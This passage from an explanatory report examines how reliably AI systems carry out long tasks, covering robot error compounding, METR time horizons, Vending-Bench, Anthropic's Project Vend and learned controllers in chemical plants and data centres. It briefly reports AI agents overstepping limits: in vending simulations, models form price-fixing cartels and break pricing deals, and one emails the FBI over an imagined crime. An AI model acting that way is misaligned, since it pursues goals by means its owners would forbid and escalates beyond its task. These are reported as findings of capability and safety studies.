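| The same, but half of all failures destroy the part | 57% |

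The last row covers work such as fitting a glass window into a pump's oil reservoir. A robot arm can try again if it closes its gripper beside the glass, but not if it drops the glass.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the gripper's rubber pads have worn smooth, both attempts will probably fail for the same reason. Language models often fail this way too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, so running it again would have helped only with the rest.

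### Drift in policies trained by imitation

When a robot has learned from demonstrations, one bad movement makes the next more likely, because its training included few recoveries from mistakes. The arm can keep drifting away from anything in the demonstrations, so a constant error rate is a poor assumption.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let ε be the policy's chance of a mistake in situations the expert would have reached. If each bad step costs at most 1, then

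expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + *T*²ε.

The square appears because the first mistake can come at any of *T* steps, and in the worst case every later step is also bad. Over 100 steps with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, the policy could average up to 10 more bad steps than the expert. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the figure would be 0.1. Many robots do much better than the worst case because the arm can often still finish the job after a small error.

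A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner controls the robot, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and the training procedure adds these examples to the data. After enough rounds, the number of extra bad steps is roughly *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now measured in situations the learner itself reaches. The factor *u* is the largest number of extra bad steps one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert can correct any mistake within five steps, the example above gives about 0.5 extra bad steps, apart from the constant. For the dropped glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, which removes DAgger's advantage.

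The corrections that people gave π0.6 when it got stuck serve the same purpose. Producing movements in chunks may also help, because the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to drift.

### Household jobs in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University organised the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which teams had to get a simulated two-armed robot on wheels to do 50 household jobs. These included making microwave popcorn and putting away Halloween decorations. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, averaging about seven minutes each. A team earned partial credit for each part of a job's goal that its robot achieved.

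The winning entry, which Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak describe in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), was based on π0.5 and scored 26%. They added a component that tracks which stage of the job the robot has reached. A closed fridge looks the same on camera whether the robot is about to open it or has just shut it. They also wrote correction rules by hand for this challenge.

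The score includes partial credit, so the robot must have finished fewer than 26% of its jobs. The result is a year old and predates the general language models that began controlling robots in September 2026. It still measures what 1,200 hours of demonstrations could achieve on jobs lasting several minutes.

### Carrying out a plan that is already known

A long task can also fail because the plan was wrong from the start. Sinha and colleagues ruled this out by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

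Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge. Sinha and colleagues therefore think *The Illusion of Thinking* mistook errors in execution for an inability to reason.

The error rate also rose during a run. To find out why, the researchers changed the record of the model's earlier answers. With an entirely correct record, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the model made next, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Making the model larger did not fix this. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may continue a page of wrong sums with another wrong one. Drift in robots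 is similar, since there too one mistake makes the next more likely.

Earlier errors did not make models less accurate if they had been trained to reason before answering. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate after a history full of errors as after one with none, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting the history helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

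Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. At a success rate of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in every 9,800 additions, and Gemini about one in every 540. These models are from 2025, and a spreadsheet does this task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

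Later studies tested more varied tasks to find out why models fail. *LEAD* (2026), which used long puzzles, also attributes many failures to execution and describes a "no-recovery bottleneck". As *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises it, an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result often can't detect it and go back, so the mistake spreads through the rest of the run.

Planning mistakes still matter, especially when they remove the means of recovery. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups too early while repairing a database. The step may look sensible on its own, but it can make later mistakes permanent. A machine shop would make a similar mistake if it dismantled a fixture before inspecting the last housing.

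### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks in its earlier suite, it paid professionals to do the work and averaged their successful times. It then ran each model about six times per task and fitted a curve of the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls. The value *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster than a person would, and the figure doesn't mean that it can run unattended for eight hours.

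In METR's original study in March 2025, the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take over four hours. METR published its latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

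The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR warned in May that its earlier tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The new set contains longer tasks, but most of the times humans need to complete them are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Plausible errors in the human times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

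Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A model can sometimes finish a week's work and still be too unreliable for a production line, which would need a success rate far above 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes. The ratio between the first two figures is illustrative, and METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

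### From software to physical work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. In the November tests, it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

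In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the gap between tests and ordinary work is enormous. He compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he put the horizon for real work at roughly 15 minutes or less at both companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. These multiples are rough because he relied on estimates derived from a general index of AI capability, not on METR's measurements of the same models. Some of the staff's tasks may also have been impossible. But even if the multiples are ten times too high, a model would do noticeably worse at ordinary office work than its test results suggest.

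Mistakes are harder to undo in physical work than in software. A programmer can rerun the tests after every change and restore an earlier version if something breaks, but nobody can restore a casting after the cutter has taken off too much metal.

METR also distinguishes a long task from a short one repeated many times. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because people could split them up and work in parallel. By that definition, machining the 200 pump housings is mostly a 24-minute job repeated 200 times, and a warehouse robot picking thousands of separate items does similar work. A failed housing wastes one casting and doesn't ruin the other 199. Managing the whole order is the longer task, because a promise made to the customer in the first week limits what the shop can do in the third.

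### Running a small business for months

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests this kind of management with a simulated vending machine. In the original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, a language model had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee over thousands of steps. Models could do each of these jobs but often lost track of the business as a whole. *Autonomous Organizations*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the company's founders, describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet imagined a cybercrime and emailed the FBI. Such breakdowns did not coincide with when the model's memory of the run filled up, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

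Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its average final balance across five runs. Futurism reports just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models made a profit, but far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculated a good strategy could earn.

Newer models have not improved in every respect. In a simulation with competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Claude Fable 5 did less well than expected and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Price-fixing is a different problem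 from execution errors, since a model can pursue profit steadily for a simulated year and still use means that its owner would forbid.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop. In early 2025 they put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people restocked the shop. It kept notes on things like cash flow because the full history was too long for the model to process.

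The shop lost money. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and its worst loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When a customer pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On the morning of 1 April it told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode or how it ended.

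Results improved in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that, by December, newer Claude models with better tools were running machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had mostly stopped. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

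A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. People still approved purchases, stacked the shelves and stepped in when staff tricked the agents. The models, tools and procedures all changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

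### Checks, memory and recoverable stages

The chief executive's failure suggests that a checker should be able to catch mistakes the worker can't. A measuring probe catches such mistakes in a bore, and a test program catches them in software. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) applies this idea to language models by dividing long work into stages and auditing each one independently before the next begins.

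Frequent checks are also easier than a single inspection at the end. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find mistakes in records of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy at finding the first mistake was 11 to 22 percentage points lower than usual.

Checking every small step can make even an unreliable model very accurate, as long as another attempt costs little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a task of a million steps by splitting it up, detecting errors locally and taking votes. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system asked a small language model again and again until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99.8% of the time, its mistakes are independent and the required lead is three votes, the chance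 of choosing a wrong move is about

(0.002 / 0.998)³ ≈ 8 in a billion.

Over a million moves, that gives a success rate of about 99%. The system had the solution method from the start, so it only had to carry it out, not plan it. A robot can take votes on where to place its gripper, but if it drops a glass window, it can't try again with the same one.

Models that work for a long time have to compress their records, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how this can silently delete a safety rule. A rule that nobody has broken doesn't come up again, so a program that keeps only what seems relevant to the current work may discard it. In the pump shop, the lost rule might be a note from the first day that one fixture has a crack and must not hold castings at full clamping pressure. A simple precaution would be to store such rules separately, outside the records being compressed.

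Stages also reduce the work repeated after a failure. Suppose the same 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, are divided into ten stages of ten. Each attempt at a stage then succeeds 90.4% of the time. With a perfect check after each stage and up to three attempts at each, the system completes the whole task 99% of the time. It performs about 111 steps on average, compared with about 273 if it repeated the entire task until it succeeded. If the checks catch only 90% of failures, the success rate falls to 89%, so better checks would help far more than extra retries.

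This works only if the system can return to the start of a stage, which in machining depends on where the irreversible steps fall. Machinists already plan for this when they bore a chamber. They stop slightly short of the final diameter, measure the bore, adjust the tool and only then take the finishing cut. They do this because they can make another pass if the bore is too small, but have to scrap the part if it is too large.

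## How does machine learning control chemical plants and other continuous processes?

Machine learning systems now run parts of some chemical plants and cooling systems for months at a time, by adjusting valves and target values that engineers have chosen. They usually work inside conventional control systems, which enforce the safety limits and take over if the learned system fails. Small errors are also easier to correct in continuous processes than in machining. If a distillation column runs two degrees too cold, for example, a little more steam will usually warm it up again.

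### Feedback loops in a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Steam heats the mixture at the bottom, and vapour rises through a stack of trays, becoming richer in the liquid that boils at a lower temperature. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and removes higher-boiling material from the rising vapour.

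Each important temperature, flow and liquid level normally has its own feedback loop, designed to keep it at a target value called the *set point*. Most loops use PID control, which is the proportional-integral formula used in servo drives plus a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing.

Separate loops can work against each other. If the bottom loop adds steam, more heavy vapour reaches the top, so the top loop increases the reflux, which cools the bottom again. An experienced operator or a program can choose set points that suit each other. According to Yokogawa (2022), a statement by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the materials company JSR, such programs use a mathematical model to predict the process and pass set points to the PID loops. The best-known method of this kind is model predictive control.

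### One cycle of model predictive control

At each cycle, the controller looks for the sequence of moves *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ that minimises

Σ [(*y*ₖ − *r*)² + *w*(*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁)²],

subject to

*y*ₖ = *f*(*y*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ, *d*), with *u* and *y* inside their allowed ranges.

The sum penalises any gap between the predicted measurement *y* and its target *r*. It also penalises abrupt moves, with *w* setting how heavily. The function *f* is the process model, and *d* represents disturbances such as the weather.

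Suppose a tray near the bottom of the column should be at 90 °C but has fallen to 88 °C in cold rain. Let *e* be the temperature error and *v* the extra steam in tonnes per hour. For each five-minute period, the process model is

*e*ₖ = 0.8*e*ₖ₋₁ + *v*ₖ − 0.4.

The 0.8 means a fifth of any error fades by itself each period, and the −0.4 is the controller's estimate of the rain's effect. The steam limit is 1.5 tonnes per hour above normal, because too much vapour would stop the liquid from draining down the trays. With *w* = 0.02, four possible plans for the next 15 minutes compare as follows.

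| Extra steam in each period | Predicted errors (°C) | Cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, −2 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.6, −1.3, −1.0 | 5.25 | Yes |
| 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 | −0.5, 0, 0 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 2.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 | No, too much steam |

The controller picks the third plan but applies only its first move, raising the steam set point by 1.5. A PID loop then opens the valve. Five minutes later the rain is heavier and the error is −0.9 instead of the predicted −0.5. The controller changes its estimate of the rain's effect to −0.8 and solves the problem again. The next move is now 1.5 instead of the 0.8 in the old plan.

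These numbers are invented, and a real controller handles many variables at once, using a solver to find the best allowed sequence directly. But the procedure is the same one V-JEPA 2-AC used to move a robot arm, except that an engineer's equation replaces the trained network.

### Where the process model comes from

Real equipment rarely follows a single straight-line equation. In *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026), one such equation for a data centre's power use was wrong by an average of 6,050 watts. Eight equations, each for a different range of workloads, reduced the average error to 425 watts. A more accurate model needs a smaller safety margin, so a controller can run equipment closer to its limits.

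A controller can also learn its model from data. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes one that controlled fans and the flow of chilled water at a Google data centre. It began with little or no knowledge of the building, made small random changes within safe ranges, and fitted a linear model to the results. After a few hours of this, it could run the cooling safely, according to *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021). The system cut costs by 17.9%, a result that *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) calls "rigorously documented". Machine learning was therefore useful in process control before reinforcement learning replaced any part of the predictive controller.

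### What reinforcement learning replaces

Model predictive control searches for good moves at every cycle. Reinforcement learning can do most of this search during training, producing a policy that turns sensor readings directly into valve positions. The reward is the cost function with its sign reversed. For the column, the reward might decrease with the square of the temperature error and with the amount of steam used, and drop sharply if the liquid level left its safe range.

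As with robot arms, developers usually train the policy in a simulator. The simulator can be much more complicated than the equation in a predictive controller, because nobody has to solve it within a few minutes. But both the simulator and the reward still have to be right. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, who helped develop Yokogawa's algorithm, considers the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning and advises building knowledge of process control into the reward.

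### Two valves on a column in Yokkaichi

On 17 January 2022, JSR handed control of part of a distillation column to Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The column separated two substances with similar boiling points and used waste heat to save energy. Rain and snow could suddenly disrupt it. According to the two companies, neither PID nor advanced process control could handle these disturbances, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

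The preparations took most of an 18-month project:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it.
2. The team checked the policy against past operating data, including what it did when problems had occurred.
3. They checked it against live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
4. They connected it to the plant's control system, kept the existing safety functions and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

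The policy then ran continuously for 35 days. The products met their specifications, and the staff had to do little more than monitor it. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the test covered two valves on a butadiene column.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR business, reported that control stayed stable as the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C (Yokogawa, 2023). The same policy still worked after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023.

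The 40% figure compares the policy with human operators, who may have used extra steam to be safe, and not with a newly designed predictive controller on the same column. ENEOS Materials' decision to keep using the policy is probably better evidence than the percentage, because the company pays for the steam and for any bad batches.

### Aramco's gas plant and later products

Yokogawa's next major case, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, covers more equipment. The plant removes acid gases from natural gas by absorbing them in a solution of chemicals called amines, then uses steam to make the solution reusable. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling this process. Engineers had trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Initial results showed that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less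 electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Operators still intervened, though much less often than before.

Yokogawa has since made the technique a standard part of its main control system, CENTUM, in a version on sale since 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The learned policy now runs as a block inside the same controller as the PID loops, and operators can watch it on their usual screens, according to Le Fil IA. This should make the technique easier to install, but it doesn't show how many plants use it. Yokogawa calls fully autonomous operation an "ideal state" and the final stage of development in Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025).

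### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut the energy the company used for cooling by 40%. Other researchers criticised the claim because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. Staff found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let a later version control the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that stayed within the safety limits. Over nine months, its improvement on the data centres' past efficiency grew from 12% to about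 30%. It surprised the operators by making the water colder than usual in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

A comparison with past performance can't fully separate the AI's contribution from other changes. A later experiment in two ordinary buildings dealt with this problem much better.

### A controlled test in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a related system, BCOOLER, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane collaborated on the work. BCOOLER managed the chillers, the large refrigeration machines that cool the buildings' water, by choosing set points and switching equipment on and off.

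The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they trained the networks on the buildings' own records and retrained them every day. Given 50 sensor readings and 12 proposed settings, the networks predicted average energy use over a fixed future period, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. BCOOLER used the spread of several networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

Every five minutes it considered 100,000 possible actions. It discarded an action if

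predicted value + α × uncertainty > limit,

and from the rest it usually chose the one with the lowest

predicted energy + α × uncertainty,

where α sets how cautious it is. Take α = 1 and two actions that pass the first check. One has a predicted power use of 400 kilowatts with an uncertainty of 5, and the other 390 with an uncertainty of 30. They score 405 and 420, so BCOOLER picks the first, although its predicted consumption is higher. Occasionally it explored instead, and then uncertainty counted in an action's favour, because trying the unfamiliar action would teach the networks more.

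BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was near full capacity and there were fewer ways to run it.

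| System | Compared with | Duration | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKDPP, JSR/ENEOS column | Earlier manual control | Almost a year | 40% less steam |
| FKDPP, Fadhili gas plant | Not stated | Evaluation under way in October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam |
| Google data centres | Past efficiency | Nine months | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| BCOOLER, two buildings | Tuned rule-based controller, alternate days | Three months each | 9% and 13% less energy |

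The smallest savings in the table come from the most careful comparison, against a controller that engineers had already tuned. Weaker comparisons may have inflated the other figures, though the processes differ too much to prove it. A plant manager would be wise to expect savings closer to 10% than to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* describes a more recent case in which reinforcement learning from recorded data saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. The earlier predictive controller cut costs by 17.9%, which is in about the same range, so reinforcement learning has not shown a clear advantage over model predictive control in cooling.

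### When a prediction ignores the action

Luo and colleagues also ran into the problem that Judea Pearl describes. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings barely varied in its records. Networks trained on these records could predict energy use accurately from the weather and demand without using the proposed settings. Such networks would be useless for control because they would predict the same energy use for every action.

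An ordinary accuracy score didn't reveal the fault, so the researchers changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected, for instance when the chilled water was half a degree Fahrenheit warmer. They also preferred to train on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, because it had tried many more combinations of settings. BCOOLER thus overcame Pearl's obstacle by running its own trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) similarly criticises researchers in the field for rarely connecting a forecast's accuracy to the energy it saves.

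### Hard limits and fallback controllers

An ordinary program can enforce a limit on an action with certainty. If the steam set point must not exceed 11.5 tonnes per hour, the program rejects 12. A limit on a result is harder to guarantee, because keeping the tray below 95 °C half an hour from now depends on a prediction. BCOOLER had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, and it could guarantee only the limits on its actions. Both BCOOLER and the rule-based controller sometimes broke the others, partly because people had set some of them too tightly.

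Writing the limits down took a lot of work because building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance. Some combinations of their rules left no permitted action. When that happens, BCOOLER returns control to the rule-based controller, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

Google's data centres have a similar arrangement. The AI checks its chosen actions against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again when they arrive from the cloud. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically returns to a neutral state, changing gradually to avoid a jolt. Operators can take over at any time. They confined the AI to a narrow range of conditions, giving up some savings for safety.

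JSR kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block an operation until certain conditions hold. Neither depends on the learned policy. A fallback controller is less useful where nobody has a good automatic method. On the Yokkaichi column, the alternative to the learned policy was an experienced operator, and experienced operators become harder to find once a plant no longer needs them every day.

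### Plasma control in a tokamak

Some processes leave no time for a person to take over. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnets to keep an extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. In February 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled the plasma in the centre's tokamak. The network received 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

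The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma's position, current and shape close to the targets. A conventional controller started each experiment and then handed over to the network. The network produced several plasma shapes, and at one point held two separate plasmas in the vessel. Each experiment lasted a few seconds at most, so the results are evidence of fast, precise control but little evidence of reliability over weeks.

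### Language models in the control room

A language model with response times like those in the robot tests would be far too slow to control a tokamak, but fast enough for a process whose set points change every five minutes. Reliability is a greater obstacle. A model that chose well 99% of the time would still make about three bad choices a day on a five-minute cycle, so it would need the same limits and fallback as any other learned controller.

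Vendors have started by offering AI agents as assistants to operators. In July 2026, Emerson introduced a set of agents for Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. The company says they help operators resolve issues faster (Automation World, *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, 2026). This is a vendor's claim about advice, and it is not evidence that the agents can run a plant. Researchers have also begun to test agents on control itself. *LC-Opt* (2025) benchmarks both reinforcement learning and agentic AI on liquid cooling in data centres.

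### Planning, prediction and stored reactions

Model predictive control makes a new plan at every cycle, whereas FKDPP is closer to a stored set of responses. Yokogawa describes the trained policy as supplying a valve position for each situation, so any search took place during training. The policy kept working after changes to the plant, which suggests that it had learned more than one exact set of conditions, but nobody has published how large those changes were.

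BCOOLER lies somewhere between pattern recognition and planning. Its networks recognise patterns in sensor data, and a separate search uses their predictions to reject some actions and choose among the rest, much as AlphaZero's search uses its network. But BCOOLER compares single actions and doesn't work out a sequence. The survey of economics applications doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence could equally fit predictive control. Luo and colleagues say that the data-centre algorithm is similar to BCOOLER's. Both systems predict the effects of actions before choosing one, and this matters more than the label to the dispute about pattern recognition.

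These results show that machine learning can do more than label or describe the physical world, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle long tasks. BCOOLER made up to 13,000 decisions in each three-month test, but the effects of most mistakes in a cooling system fade, like the temperature error in the column example. The work is mostly a short task repeated many times, like machining 200 separate housings.

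People also made the decisions with longer-term consequences. Engineers chose the variables, the reward and the limits in all these cases, and none of the systems decided what the plant should make. Luo and colleagues considered letting BCOOLER decide the order in which the chillers switched on and off, but left this out because it required predictions weeks ahead. The order could change only every few weeks, and each chiller had to do its share of the work over that time.

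## How much do robots in working factories and warehouses do on their own?

Robots in some factories and warehouses now do one narrow job on their own for a whole shift. People still prepare the work, handle the exceptions and keep the machines running. The most reliable of these robots pick goods or unload boxes in warehouses. Most humanoid robots in car and electronics plants were still being tested in late 2026, and the companies running the trials seldom publish how often a person had to step in.

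### What a production line demands

A car leaves the assembly line at BMW's Regensburg plant every 57 seconds, according to BMW Group's *Smart maintenance using artificial intelligence*. A robot that supplied one part per car would handle about 505 parts in an eight-hour shift, and it would have to make any second attempt at a part within the same 57 seconds.

| Success rate per part | Failures per eight-hour shift |
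|---|---|
| 90% | About 50 |
| 96% | About 20 |
| 99% | About 5 |
| 99.9% | One every two shifts |

A BMW team has spent six years on software that monitors conveyors for early signs of faults, and it now prevents at least 500 minutes of stoppages a year in vehicle assembly. A 96% reliable robot would cause 500 minutes of stoppages in 25 shifts if every failure stopped the line for one minute. Manufacturers can prevent some of these stoppages by keeping a buffer, such as a few filled trays, between the robot and the line. A failure then doesn't stop the line if somebody corrects the tray before it is needed.

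*Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in six hours and 40 minutes, but one at a tenth does only two hours' worth. Long hours also don't help if a robot needs three minutes per part and the line's fixed pace is faster than that.

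The need for transfer varies more. A car plant can keep the same bins, lighting and parts for years, so its robots may never have to handle an unfamiliar object, while the pump shop gets new castings every few weeks.

Demonstrations rarely answer these questions. Rivière and Denain found that many seem to rely on controlled set-ups, a small range of objects and frequent resets, and companies often cut or speed up their videos. Even an honest clip is usually too short. If a robot succeeds *n* times in a row, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly

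3 / *n*.

After 20 successes in a row, a robot's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability at the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 50 hours at one attempt a minute.

### Epoch AI's five stages of readiness

Rivière and Denain counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which follow scripts or a remote operator. For each task they took the best robot of any shape and assigned the task to one of five stages:

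1. *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. *Validated in lab*: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
4. *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or operation.
5. *Production deployment*: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

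The last column below is a judgement from later evidence, not Epoch AI's own rating.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place goods of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Same stage, with larger fleets planned |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Similar handling work has reached pilots |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Better success rates, little evidence of transfer |
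| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | No clear change |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No clear change |

The package-sorting rating rested mainly on an uncut one-hour video of a humanoid from Figure. The robot spread out plastic mailers and turned parcels so that a scanner could read their barcodes. Its claimed accuracy was 95%, and it was about four times slower than an average worker. The trials at Siemens and Mercedes-Benz described below involved containers and metal brackets instead of parcels, but they took place on live production sites.

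Precise insertion has improved the most. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.6 could turn a key in a lock, but it averaged only about 52% across a set of household challenges, and nobody showed it opening an unfamiliar lock. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 89.6% on precise insertion in July 2026, but Epoch AI's task also requires the robot to handle objects it hasn't trained on, such as a new key.

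The cable rating depends heavily on how one defines the task. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, so they are hard for a robot to control. If CATL's figures are right, robots can already connect cables on an open battery pack in a working factory. Connecting them inside a PC case is harder, because the space is cramped and the robot's own hand blocks the view. In one laboratory test, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each.

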